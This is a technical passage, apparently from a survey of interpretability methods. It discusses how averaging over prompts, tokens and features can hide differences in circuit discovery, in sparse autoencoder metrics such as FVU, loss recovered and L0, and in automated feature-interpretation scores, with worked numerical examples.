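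The last row of the table is an exception. With the cruder EAP scores, the mixed circuit worked for arithmetic and failed on entity binding. The merger appeared in seven of the nine pairs tested with EAP, and in a check on GPT-2 small that ablated each edge directly. A search can therefore merge mechanisms without lowering the score, but doesn't always.

### Variants of one task

Nobody would knowingly study addition and box contents as one task. The practical question is whether prompts that researchers do group together also use different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of their four tasks. Some changed the wording, some added people or boxes, and some replaced names with labels such as "Person X". They searched for a circuit on each variant, then tested it on other variants that differed in one respect:

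> shortfall from i to j = faithfulness on j of j's own circuit − faithfulness on j of i's circuit

Some shortfalls will occur by chance, so they estimated a noise floor for each variant by resampling its 200 test prompts (a bootstrap). They drew two random samples of 200 prompts, allowing repeats, and recorded the absolute difference in the same circuit's faithfulness between the two. They did this 2,000 times and set the noise floor at the 95th percentile of the differences. A transfer fails only if the shortfall exceeds the larger of the two variants' floors. The median floor was 5.6 percentage points, and the highest was 21.9. They excluded one pair with a floor of about 122 points, caused by a denominator close to zero.

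| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All 136 pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The bottom row also pools across tasks. Entity binding supplies 101 of the 136 pairs, so the total mostly describes that task. Only 3 of 21 pairs transferred both ways on the indirect object task, while all 9 did on sequence completion.

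A one-way transfer is hard to interpret because one mechanism may include the other, or the two may partly overlap. On Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first of eight boxes scored 0.27 on questions about the last box, where the last-box circuit scored 0.93. On first-box questions, the last-box circuit did at least as well as the first-box circuit.

The seven pairs that failed both ways are better evidence of different mechanisms. The change from names to letter labels is one of these pairs in all three models. On GPT-2 small, the circuit for names scored 0.56 on letters, where the dedicated circuit scored 0.83, and the circuit for letters scored 0.60 on names, where the dedicated circuit scored 0.73. An entity binding pair is less clear, because one direction failed by only 5.9 points against a floor of 5.3.

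Noise in the test prompts can't explain why 100 of the 272 directions failed. If no variants differed, the rule would flag roughly 2.5% of them, or about seven. But the floor doesn't include noise from the circuit search, because it holds the circuit fixed. A search on a different sample of prompts would have found a somewhat different circuit, with a different score, so some failures may be due to the particular sample used.

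The rule is also biased in the other direction, because it counts only shortfalls. On Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for eight boxes scored 1.98 on prompts with two boxes, almost twice the full model's behaviour, and the rule counts this as a successful transfer.

### Name order again

The indirect object circuit's higher scores on BABA prompts than on ABBA prompts, which Miller and colleagues reported in 2024, concerned one hand-built circuit. Rai and colleagues ran separate searches for the two name orders on GPT-2 small and another on both orders together:

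| Circuit found on | Tested on ABBA | Tested on BABA | Tested on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABBA | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| BABA | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Both | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

The pooled circuit scores 0.73 on the pooled test but only 0.40 on ABBA prompts, where a circuit found on those prompts alone scores 0.59. The pooled scores are also very close to the BABA scores, which suggests that BABA prompts largely determine the average. Direct ablation of each edge gave similar results, with the pooled circuit scoring 0.57 on ABBA prompts and the ABBA-only circuit scoring 0.87. On Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, the circuits for the two orders worked almost equally well on each other's prompts.

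The same problem affects tests of single components. An informal post, *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, points out that if an intervention has an effect on one group of prompts and none on another, its average effect over both is still positive. For example, if ablating a feature lowers the logit difference by 0.8 on BABA prompts but doesn't change it on ABBA prompts, the average drop on an even mix is 0.4, and a researcher could conclude that the feature matters for the task in general. In a real case from the post, a sparse autoencoder feature seemed important for the indirect object task, but its activations showed that it was involved only in BABA prompts. The post gives no effect sizes for this case and doesn't measure how common the mistake is.

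A component can also appear in both circuits but do different work in each, which a list of heads would not show. Franco and colleagues found an example in GPT-2 small when they compared the most central circuit of the ABBA cluster with that of the BABA cluster. Many heads received similar signals in both circuits, but the signals into the name-copying head pointed in partly opposite directions (their cosine similarity was negative).

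They found a similar pattern across languages in mGPT, a multilingual model. Circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts shared components, and they clustered first by name order, then by language within each order. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, with a correlation of 0.83 between circuit distance and syntactic distance, but that correlation is suggestive at best because it comes from only six pairs of languages.

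### How much of the difference is noise?

Two circuits can also differ because the search is unstable. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this instability at each step, starting with the scores of single edges. They used the coefficient of variation:

> coefficient of variation = standard deviation of an edge's scores across prompts ÷ absolute value of their mean

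For exact scores on every edge of GPT-2 small, the coefficient was often close to 0.5. With EAP scores it was often above 1, meaning the spread was larger than the average.

These two numbers have different causes. An exact score has no estimation error, because the same prompt and corrupted version always give the same result, so a coefficient of 0.5 reflects real differences between prompt pairs. These need not be differences in mechanism, since an edge might do the same job on every prompt but contribute more on some. The additional spread with EAP comes from the approximation.

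Averaging reduces both kinds of variation. With a coefficient of variation of 1 and 1,000 independent prompts, the standard error of an edge's average is only about 3% of the average. The circuit can still be unstable because the search ranks edges on a continuous scale, then keeps or drops each one at a cut-off. If many edges near the cut-off have almost the same average, a 3% error is enough to change which of them are included.

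To measure the effect on whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 bootstrap samples of each dataset and ran the full search on every one. The Jaccard index between pairs of circuits averaged 0.561 across three models and three tasks. Two circuits of equal size with a Jaccard index of J share 2J ÷ (1 + J) of their edges, which is about 72% here. This is a demanding test because a bootstrap sample repeats some prompts and contains only about 63% of the originals.

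Paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits less, with a mean index of 0.799. This doesn't necessarily contradict the evidence that wording matters, because the two averages don't cover the same tasks. Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase the prompts for subject–verb agreement, so that task counts towards the 0.561 but not the 0.799. Circuits averaged over many prompts can also be similar even when the circuits for single prompts are not.

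The averaging rule matters too. In their formal description, this rule combines an edge's scores across prompts. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, they compared seven configurations of the search with a reference circuit, the most central of the seven results. Two of the configurations differ only in whether they take the sum of the scores, which ranks edges exactly as a mean does, or the median:

| Task | Edges, sum / median | Overlap with the reference, sum / median | Circuit error, sum / median |
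|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a later year | 16 / 10 | 0.571 / 0.086 | 0.20 / 0.20 |
| Indirect object | 7 / 6 | 0.182 / 1.000 | 0.69 / 0.69 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 25 / 21 | 1.000 / 0.840 | 0.75 / 0.75 |

On the task of choosing a later year, the reference circuit has 28 edges. An index of 0.571 is 16 ÷ 28, so all 16 edges of the circuit from the sum are in the reference. Only 3 of the 10 edges in the circuit from the median are in the reference, yet both circuits make the same number of errors. The circuits would differ like this if some edges matter on fewer than half of the prompts, because those edges would have a median score near zero but may have a large sum. A few extreme scores would have the same effect.

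The last column gives circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the model's. For the other two tasks, the error is 0.69 or higher. Those circuits fail to reproduce the model on most prompts, so their instability is weak evidence about circuits that work. The year circuits, with an error of 0.20, are stronger evidence.

### Better scores, same template differences

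The scoring method with which Wu and colleagues often made circuits more stable across samples is called CEAP (conductance-based edge attribution patching). Like EAP-IG, it moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the normal one in K small steps and records the gradient at each step:

> EAP-IG score = (total change in the activation) × (average gradient)
>
> CEAP score = sum over steps of (gradient at that step × change in the activation during that step)

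EAP-IG in effect treats the activation as changing by the same amount in each step. Suppose an edge's activation rises by 0.9 in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 2, and by 0.1 in the second, where the gradient is 0. The output changes by 1.8, which is the CEAP score. EAP-IG multiplies the total rise of 1.0 by the average gradient of 1 and gives 1.0. Another edge with a steady gradient of 1.2 and a total rise of 1.0 gets 1.2 from both methods, so EAP-IG ranks the two edges in the wrong order. Wu and colleagues proved that when contributions add up, CEAP always ranks edges correctly and EAP-IG sometimes does not.

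Circuits from CEAP were about as faithful as those from EAP-IG, so the gain in stability isn't due to choosing stable but irrelevant edges.

Circuits still differed between templates when CEAP was used to find them. Wu and colleagues used it to find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Noise in the scores can't explain this pattern, because it would have lowered the overlap within the groups as well. Circuits also differed by template on the indirect object task and in Pythia-160M.

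One possible reason is that the two templates may require different work from the model. In "The teachers from the parents", the verb has to agree with "teachers", which comes early, so the model has to carry information from that word to the end of the text. In "The teachers that the parent", the verb has to agree with "parent", which is the last word, so the information is already there.

### What overlap can and cannot tell

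The Jaccard index has no fixed scale, and similar values can mean quite different things:

| What differed between the two circuits | Jaccard index | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (two random sets of 5% of edges) | 0.026 | Rai and colleagues |
| The half of one variant's prompts used in the search | 0.580 | Rai and colleagues |
| The variant, for pairs that failed to transfer either way | 0.30 to 0.48 | Rai and colleagues |
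| The bootstrap sample | 0.561 | Méloux and colleagues |

The first row follows from the circuit size. Two random sets that each contain a share p of the edges have an expected index of about p ÷ (2 − p), which is 0.026 for p = 5%. Unequal sizes also limit the index. In the later-year example, a circuit of 10 edges could score at most 10 ÷ 28, or 0.357, against a reference of 28 edges.

The half-against-half comparison is the most useful baseline because it shows how much two circuits differ when the task and wording are the same. An overlap of 0.45 between variants is a modest drop from a baseline of 0.580, but would be a large drop from 0.95.

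The choice of parts has an even larger effect on how much the prompts seem to share. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts in six tasks, then collected the parts that appeared in at least half of a task's circuits. This common core covered a median of 88.6% of a prompt's circuit when the parts were attention heads and whole multilayer perceptrons, but 3.9% when they were single neurons.

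High overlap between the larger parts doesn't show that the prompts share a mechanism specific to the task. Core circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, about the same as Rai and colleagues found for two halves of one variant. Ablating another task's core lowered accuracy only 0.7 percentage points less than ablating the task's own, while for neurons the difference was 29.4 points. Li and Subramani also compared circuits found by two scoring methods on the same task. The circuits had an index of 0.23, so the choice of method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did.

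Low overlap can also be misleading. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares circuits from different groups of inputs in five models. The circuits differ, but the edge scores behind them are nearly proportional, with cosine similarities between 0.948 and 0.987. For example, suppose six edges score 10, 8, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 on one group, and 10, 8, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 on another. The cosine similarity is 0.999, but a search that keeps the four highest-scoring edges finds two circuits that share only the top two, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.33.

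Cosine similarity has the opposite weakness, since a few large scores can hide real differences among the smaller ones. Rai and colleagues' transfer test avoids both problems by checking whether one group's circuit works on the other group's prompts. This matters for the mixed arithmetic circuit, which has an index of only 0.27 with the dedicated arithmetic circuit but is equally faithful on arithmetic.

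### Splitting a task by mechanism

If a model uses different mechanisms for different prompts, researchers can group the prompts before averaging. Rai and colleagues propose scoring every edge on each prompt and marking the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total absolute score. They then compress each prompt's pattern of marked edges to 20 numbers, cluster the prompts, and run an ordinary circuit search on each cluster.

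On a mix of indirect object and sequence completion prompts for GPT-2 small, the grouping produced seven clusters, none of which contained prompts from both tasks. For the seven pairs of variants that failed to transfer in either direction, all of the indirect object prompts and 87% to 99% of the entity binding prompts landed in a cluster dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random assignment.

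Different clusters don't guarantee different mechanisms, so Rai and colleagues also tested the circuits from each cluster. As a control, they split the prompts at random and searched for a circuit in each part. In four of the seven pairs of variants, the clusters showed a clear division, with different circuits covering different variants. The random split showed a division in two of the pairs. For the other pairs, the clusters were not consistently better than random ones.

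This control matters because anyone who tries enough ways of dividing a dataset will eventually find one with a large gap. In the discussion of the *Population Statistics* post, its author warns that testing many possible explanations for the variance would be p-hacking, which means searching until some pattern looks significant by chance. Clusters also pose practical problems, because a new prompt has to be assigned to one of them and a cluster may have no description that a person can understand.

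### Is the task a natural unit?

Wu and colleagues draw a more sceptical conclusion. People can phrase a task in countless ways, so if circuits depend on the template, no dataset can yield a complete circuit for the task. An edit to a circuit may then work on every template tested and fail on a new one. They attribute this partly to current models, which use redundant algorithms where one would do.

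They tested whether sparser models avoid this, using models trained with most of their weights at zero. On two Python coding tasks, these models still used different circuits for different templates. Circuits for different templates overlapped more as the weights became sparser, but so did circuits for different tasks, by a comparable amount on one of the two tasks. The overlap may have increased simply because the sparser models had fewer parts available.

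Transfer between prompts isn't equally poor for every task. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Rai and colleagues found that circuits for three wordings of an addition question scored between 0.96 and 1.03 on one another's prompts, so one circuit seems to be enough for those wordings. Whether a task as people define it matches a single mechanism needs to be tested for each task and model, and success on a few wordings doesn't establish it for all the others.

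Wu and colleagues also suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. This is close to splitting prompts by mechanism, but the boundaries between tasks depend on the level of detail and on how much two circuits must overlap to count as the same. By this definition, the clusters Franco and colleagues found would make the indirect object prompts two tasks for GPT-2 small and more than two for Pythia-160M.

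## Pooling over tokens: reconstruction error, loss recovered and L0

Researchers write the prompts in a circuit study themselves, so they can split them by template or name order. The main scores for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) average over hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary text, which has no such labels. The scores also differ in how they weight tokens, so two scores for the same SAE can mostly reflect different parts of the text.

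### Reconstruction error and large activations

Mean squared error is the plain average, over tokens, of the squared distance between an activation x and the SAE's reconstruction x̂. Activations are much larger in some layers than in others, so researchers usually divide by how much the activations vary. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, which released more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, call the result the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

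> FVU = (sum of squared errors over all tokens) ÷ (sum of squared distances from the average activation)

Explained variance is 1 − FVU. Like the ratio of means for circuits, FVU weights each token by its share of the denominator, so a token ten times as far from the average activation as the others counts as much as a hundred of them.

Suppose 99 tokens each have a squared distance of 100 from the average and a squared error of 25, so the SAE misses 25% of the variance on each. One more token has a squared distance of 10,000 and a squared error of 100, so the SAE misses 1%. The pooled FVU is 2,575 ÷ 19,900, or 12.9%, because the one large token has about half the weight. *Tokenized SAEs* (Dooms and Wilhelm, 2025) instead divides the length of the error by the length of the activation on each token. Averaging those ratios gives every token the same weight.

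Vision models provide a measured example. They cut an image into square patches and treat each patch as a token, and a few patches get unusually long activation vectors. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, call a patch an outlier token if its activation is longer than a set threshold. They mainly studied CLIP, a family of models that match images with captions, but trained SAEs on twelve vision models in total and scored them on all tokens and on outlier tokens alone:

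| Model | FVU, all / outlier | L0, all / outlier | Cosine similarity of x and x̂, all / outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | 9.9% / 2.1% | 30.2 / 13.1 | 0.923 / 0.998 |
| CLIP-L/14 | 17.6% / 4.2% | 29.3 / 14.2 | 0.873 / 0.999 |
| DINOv2-B | 3.9% / 0.1% | 29.4 / 7.3 | 0.911 / 0.999 |
| DeiT3-S | 12.3% / 8.1% | 32.1 / 20.3 | 0.941 / 0.956 |

In all twelve models, the SAE reconstructed outlier tokens better and used fewer features on them. The figures for all tokens include these outliers, so they overstate how well the SAEs do on ordinary patches.

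In the DINOv2-B row, the pooled FVU is only 3.9%, but the cosine similarity is 0.911. A reconstruction x̂ with that cosine similarity to x has a squared error of at least 1 − 0.911², or 17%, of the squared length of x. The pooled FVU is probably lower because a few very large activations, which the SAE reconstructs almost perfectly, supply most of the variance. Cosine similarity ignores length and gives each patch equal weight, so it better reflects the reconstruction of a typical patch.

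### Start-of-text and padding tokens

Many language models also produce outliers, in the form of an exceptionally large activation on the marker that opens a text. Karvonen and colleagues leave this marker out of every evaluation in *SAEBench*, along with the end marker and the padding tokens that bring all sequences in a batch to the same length, because some SAEs were not trained on these tokens. The *Gemma Scope* SAEs are an example, and Lieberum and colleagues also leave special tokens out of their evaluation.

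Including the start token could change FVU in either direction. Suppose an SAE has an FVU of 25% on ordinary tokens, and the start token's squared distance from the average is 100 times that of an ordinary token:

| | 128-token sequences | 1,024-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Start token left out | 25% | 25% |
| Included, perfectly reconstructed | 14% | 23% |
| Included, error as large as its squared distance | 58% | 32% |

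The same SAE can score from 14% to 58%, depending on whether it trained on the start token, whether the evaluation includes that token, and how long the sequences are. L0 is much less sensitive, because the start token contributes only 1/128 of the weight in its mean. If the SAE activates one feature on the start token and 32 on every other token, mean L0 is 31.8 instead of 32.

Unmasked padding can distort any of these averages. In a batch of sequences padded to 128 tokens, a 32-token text needs 96 padding tokens, so three quarters of the positions in that sequence's average contain no text.

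### Loss recovered

Loss recovered is a ratio of average losses, with the zeroed activations as its floor. A made-up text with easy and hard tokens shows what the averages can conceal:

| Tokens | Share of text | Original loss | Loss with SAE | Loss with zeros | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 2.0 | 2.05 | 12 | 99.5% |
| Hard | 10% | 6.0 | 8.0 | 12 | 66.7% |
| All | 100% | 2.4 | 2.645 | 12 | 97.4% |

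The score for the whole text is (12 − 2.645) ÷ (12 − 2.4), or 97.4%. Each token's weight is the gap between its original loss and its loss with zeros. This gap is 10 for easy tokens and 6 for hard ones, so the hard tokens make up 10% of the text but only 6.25% of the total weight. Yet they account for 82% of the loss that the SAE adds (0.2 of the 0.245 average increase). In general, loss recovered gives the least weight to tokens that the model predicts badly.

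The zero baseline also makes most SAEs look good. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* lists the scores of one *Gemma Scope* SAE. The loss is 2.94 with the original activations, 3.05 with the SAE and 12.44 with zeros. Guessing uniformly among Gemma 2's roughly 256,000 tokens would give a loss of about 12.45, so zeroing this layer makes the model's predictions about as bad as uniform guessing. Relative to that baseline, the SAE recovers 98.8% of the loss, which the page rounds to 0.99. Any increase in loss between about 0.05 and 0.14 would give the same rounded score, even though the largest increase is about three times the smallest. The same SAE explains only 75% of the variance in the activations.

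Lieberum and colleagues use the increase in loss itself as their main measure of quality. It has no denominator, so the overall score is the average of the scores for each group of tokens, weighted by group size. In the example, the increase is 0.05 on the 90% of tokens that are easy and 2.0 on the 10% that are hard, so the overall increase is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.245.

Decreases in loss on some tokens can still cancel increases on others, because a poor reconstruction sometimes happens to make the correct next token more likely. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's predicted probabilities have moved, avoids this because it can't be negative on any token. For the SAE above, it averages 0.10, close to the 0.11 increase in loss.

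A breakdown of the loss by token shows which predictions became worse, but the faulty reconstruction may be at a different token. Attention heads in later layers read from earlier positions, so the loss on one token depends on the reconstructions of all the tokens before it.

### The same L0 with different allocations

A mean L0 of 32 could come from an SAE that uses 32 features on every token, or from one that uses 4 on half of the tokens and 60 on the rest. Two common designs differ in this way. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest feature activations on each token. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed keeping the n × k largest activations across a batch of n tokens, so the number of features can vary from token to token.

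This example has two tokens and a budget of k = 2. The candidate activations are 9, 8, 7 and 1 on token A, and 3, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 on token B. For simplicity, we assume the feature directions are at right angles, so leaving out an activation adds its square to the error.

| | Features kept on A | Features kept on B | Mean L0 | Error on A | Error on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 9, 8 | 3, 0.5 | 2 | 50 | 0.2 |
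| BatchTopK | 9, 8, 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.45 |

TopK activates a feature on token B when activating one on token A would have been far more useful. *Priors in Time* (2025) formalizes the difference between TopK and BatchTopK with Lagrange multipliers, which act as a penalty for each extra feature. TopK has a separate penalty for each token, while BatchTopK has one penalty for the whole batch and so activates features wherever they reduce the error most.

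Bussmann and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. At a mean L0 of 32, BatchTopK had a lower reconstruction error than TopK and increased the language model's loss less. It used a single feature on some tokens and more than 80 on others. The distribution of features per token had a separate peak at the low end from the start-of-text token. Karvonen and colleagues also found that BatchTopK had the best loss recovered for a given L0 below 100, followed by TopK. At an L0 between 100 and 500, most designs performed about equally well.

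BatchTopK fixes the mean L0 at its target, k, only during training. Afterwards, a feature counts as active if its activation exceeds a fixed threshold, which is the average, over several batches, of the smallest activation kept in each. The mean L0 on new data can therefore differ from k. Ro and colleagues trained with k = 30 and measured means close to it, between 29.3 and 32.3, on new images from the same collection. On outlier tokens alone, the means ranged from 7.3 to 28.7.

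The distribution matters to anyone who uses an SAE to understand a particular output. A token may have one active feature or 80 when the published L0 is 32. A lower average error also doesn't show whether the features are easier to interpret, which Bussmann and colleagues did not test directly.

### Which tokens are hard to reconstruct

Rare tokens are one group that SAEs have difficulty reconstructing. Dooms and Wilhelm ran GPT-2 small on single tokens, each placed directly after the start marker, and measured how well a published set of SAEs reconstructed the activations. In all three layers they examined, the error fell as the token's frequency in web text rose. The SAEs also used fewer features for common tokens.

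They attribute this to the training data, in which some short sequences are more than a million times as common as others, so an SAE can lower its average error by memorising the common ones. To counter this, they added a lookup table that supplies a standard vector for each token, which leaves the features to describe the context. The new SAEs matched the reconstruction quality of ordinary ones with about 25% fewer active features. The frequency result comes from isolated tokens, so the effect may be larger or smaller in running text.

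A token-weighted average has the same imbalance as the training data. If "the" occurs 10,000 times in the test text and "arbitrage" occurs once, "the" has 10,000 times the weight. Averaging over vocabulary entries instead would weight both words equally and probably give a higher error.

Loss and reconstruction error also vary with a token's position in the text. Language models tend to predict later tokens better because they have more context. Lieberum and colleagues found the opposite trend for SAEs, with reconstruction error close to zero on the first few tokens and higher later in the sequence. For this reason, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, dropped the first 200 positions of each 1,024-token text. *SAEBench* uses 128-token sequences, which fall entirely within that dropped range. Its reconstruction scores are suitable for comparing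 SAEs with each other, but they may be too optimistic for long documents.

Some of the difficulty with later tokens seems to come from information that carries over from earlier text. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) adds a weighted contribution from the features active a few tokens earlier to a standard SAE's reconstruction of each token. This removed part of the error in natural documents, but the gain shrank as the distance between the tokens grew. It disappeared when the earlier features came from text made of sentences from unrelated documents. An SAE that encodes each token separately therefore misses some of the information the model carries over from earlier in the document.

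The evidence that error varies with subject matter is more indirect. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares the general-purpose *Gemma Scope* SAEs with SAEs trained on clinical text. The general SAEs left more error on clinical text that a linear function of the activation could predict, which suggests that they lacked features for patterns an SAE could in principle represent. An SAE's average on web text may therefore be a poor guide to its performance on clinical text, although this comparison does not measure how much one SAE's error changes between the two.

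### How predictable the error is

Engels and colleagues asked how much of the variation between tokens is predictable. They fitted a linear regression on 150,000 tokens to predict the size of the SAE's error from the original activation, then tested it on another 97,000. It explained between 70% and 95% of the variance in error size for most SAEs, but did worse in the first and last few layers. Simpler predictors, such as token identity, L0, activation length and the model's loss, did significantly worse, except that token identity did better in the first few layers.

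They also compared SAEs of different sizes and found that a small SAE's error on each token, multiplied by a constant, predicted larger SAEs' errors well. The larger SAEs therefore mostly have high error on the same tokens. A larger dictionary lowers the average error without making the errors much more even across tokens.

An SAE always makes the same error on the same token in the same text, so these differences are not sampling noise. More test data would make the average more precise but leave the spread between tokens unchanged. The regression could also be used to flag tokens on which an SAE's features are likely to give an incomplete description of the model's activations.

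### When a token-weighted mean is right

A token-weighted mean suits claims about the total effect on a stated kind of text. For example, the mean increase in loss on web text measures how much worse the model predicts each token, on average, with the SAE in place. Multiplying the mean L0 by the number of tokens gives the total number of feature activations to store or inspect for a corpus. A token-weighted mean is also a fair way to compare two SAEs if both use the same text, sequence length and mask.

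An average over all tokens is the wrong summary for claims about individual tokens, a rare group of tokens, or another kind of text. If 1% of tokens are drug names and an SAE adds 3.0 to the loss on each of them, they raise the average loss by only 0.03. That rise is negligible for the corpus as a whole, but the increase on drug names would matter a great deal to someone using the SAE to study how the model handles prescriptions.

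FVU weights tokens by their squared distance from the average activation. This makes it a reasonable measure of how much of a layer's total variance the SAE fails to capture, but not of how well the SAE reconstructs a typical token.

### Positions in circuit discovery

Circuit searches also average over tokens, though less visibly. The behaviour under study usually concerns only the answer token, but the same connection between two components exists at every position in the prompt. Most automated methods add up its scores over all the positions before they rank it. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, identify two problems with this, which a made-up prompt of four tokens can illustrate:

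| Edge | Score at each position | Sum | Sum of absolute scores | Largest absolute score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite effects | 6, −6, 0, 0 | 0 | 12 | 6 |
| One strong effect | 5, 0, 0, 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Many weak effects | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 |

The sum ranks the edge with opposite effects last, even though it has the largest effect at any single position. Its effects cancel within one prompt, just as effects can cancel between prompts. The sum also ranks the edge with many weak effects above the edge with one strong effect. Haklay and colleagues call this overestimation, but whether it is depends on the purpose of the ranking. If the effects are additive, ablating the weak edge at every position would change the output more than ablating the strong one.

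They measured both problems on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. To isolate cancellation, they ranked the edges twice, by the sum of absolute scores and by a sum in which scores from different positions could cancel. Among the top 1% of edges, 17.1% differed between the two rankings. Only 3.9% differed when they used the same formula on different subsets of the data, so chance explains little of the change. The corresponding figures for overestimation were 17.5% and 3.6%.

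Their alternative, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), scores each edge separately at each position, along with the links through which attention heads move information between positions. On the task of choosing a later year, PEAP found circuits with orders of magnitude fewer edges than the older method's, and they were about as faithful. Part of this reduction comes from how edges are counted, since an ordinary circuit for a 15-token prompt has to include an edge at all 15 positions, while a position-aware circuit can include it at just one.

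Keeping positions separate is harder when averaging over prompts with different wordings. Haklay and colleagues solve this with a schema, which divides every prompt into labelled spans. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", the word "war" is the subject, and in another prompt the subject may be the two words "Black Plague". The method adds up scores within each span and averages them over prompts. A language model can write the schema and label the prompts. When it was also given the tokens that mattered most to the model under study, the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those from human-made schemas. But all prompts must have the same spans in the same order, so ABBA and BABA prompts would need separate schemas if the spans distinguished the two names.

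*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) builds circuits from SAE features. It keeps positions separate for prompts from a template, where matching positions play the same role, and sums effects over positions for other text. Summing is hard to avoid when positions have no shared meaning, but the circuit can then miss effects that cancel across positions.

Ignoring token positions also limits what a comparison of circuits can show. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found no reliable evidence that models process common and rare tokens differently, but its circuits are connections between components without token positions, so it did not test for position-level differences. Researchers can check how much an edge's scores cancel across positions on their own task by computing both the signed sum and the sum of absolute scores. This takes little extra compute because both sums use the same position-level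 scores.

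## Pooling over features: when a stable mean hides unstable feature scores

Reconstruction error, loss recovered and L0 describe an SAE as a whole, but people use SAEs to find out what individual features represent. An SAE's interpretability score is an average over a sample of features, and it can stay almost the same from one test to the next while the list of highest-scoring features changes almost completely.

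### How a feature gets its score

A dictionary can hold millions of features, too many for people to examine by hand, so researchers leave the work to language models. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, developed the method for single neurons. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, applied it to SAE features in these steps:

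1. Run the model on a large collection of text (10 million tokens in their case) and record where each feature is active.
2. Show a language model, the explainer, 40 short passages that activate the feature, with the active tokens marked, and ask it to describe the pattern.
3. Give the description to another language model, the scorer, and test whether it can predict where the feature is active.
4. Take the mean or median of the scores over many features.

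The third step has several versions:

| Score | What the scorer does | How its answers become a score | Score for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | predicts how strongly the feature activates | correlation of predicted and actual activations | 0 |
| Detection | decides whether each passage activates the feature | AUC | 0.5 |
| Fuzzing | decides whether the marked tokens in a passage are ones that activate the feature | AUC | 0.5 |
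| Purity | rates how clearly each passage expresses the described concept | average precision | share of passages that express the concept |

AUC is the probability that a random activating example gets a higher prediction than a random non-activating one, with ties counting as half. When the scorer only answers yes or no, AUC equals the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of example. A scorer that is right on 90% of activating examples and 50% of non-activating ones has an AUC of 0.70.

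Purity comes from *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025). The scorer rates each passage 0, 1 or 2, and the researchers discard the ambiguous 1s. They then rank the remaining passages by the feature's activation and check whether those that express the concept come first. If the order is concept, other, concept, the precision is 1/1 at the first concept passage and 2/3 at the second, so the average precision is 0.83.

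The four scores can differ widely for the same feature. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature for web addresses that scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. The scorer could easily distinguish links from other text but could not predict which part of a link would activate the feature. Across 800 descriptions, the rank correlation with simulation was 0.75 for fuzzing and 0.44 for detection.

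### The intraclass correlation

If a score measures a property of the feature, repeating the test with other passages should give a similar result. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how far this is true:

> ICC = variance between features ÷ (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance between features comes from stable differences, and the variance within features from changes in the same feature's score when researchers repeat the test. Here are two made-up scores for three features, each tested twice:

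| | Steady score, test 1 / test 2 | Shuffled score, test 1 / test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 0.5 / 0.6 | 0.5 / 0.7 |
| Feature B | 0.7 / 0.6 | 0.7 / 0.9 |
| Feature C | 0.9 / 0.9 | 0.9 / 0.5 |
| Mean | 0.7 / 0.7 | 0.7 / 0.7 |

For the steady score, the variance within features is 0.0033. The three features' averages (0.55, 0.65 and 0.90) have a variance of 0.0325. Each average covers two tests, so noise adds half of the within-feature variance to that figure. Subtracting it leaves 0.0308 for stable differences between features. The ICC is 0.0308 ÷ (0.0308 + 0.0033), or 0.90.

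For the shuffled score, the variance within features is 0.04, so noise alone should give the averages a variance of 0.02. Their actual variance is only 0.01, so the estimated variance from stable differences is −0.01 and the ICC is −0.33. An estimate can be negative even though a true variance can't, and a negative estimate here means that the data show no stable differences between the features. The mean is 0.7 in all four tests, so comparing means doesn't reveal any difference between the two scores.

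### Stable means, unstable features

Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, ran such tests on all four scores. They used an SAE for Pythia-160M and one for Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model, and aimed for about 250 active features in each experiment. They varied four parts of the procedure, one at a time:

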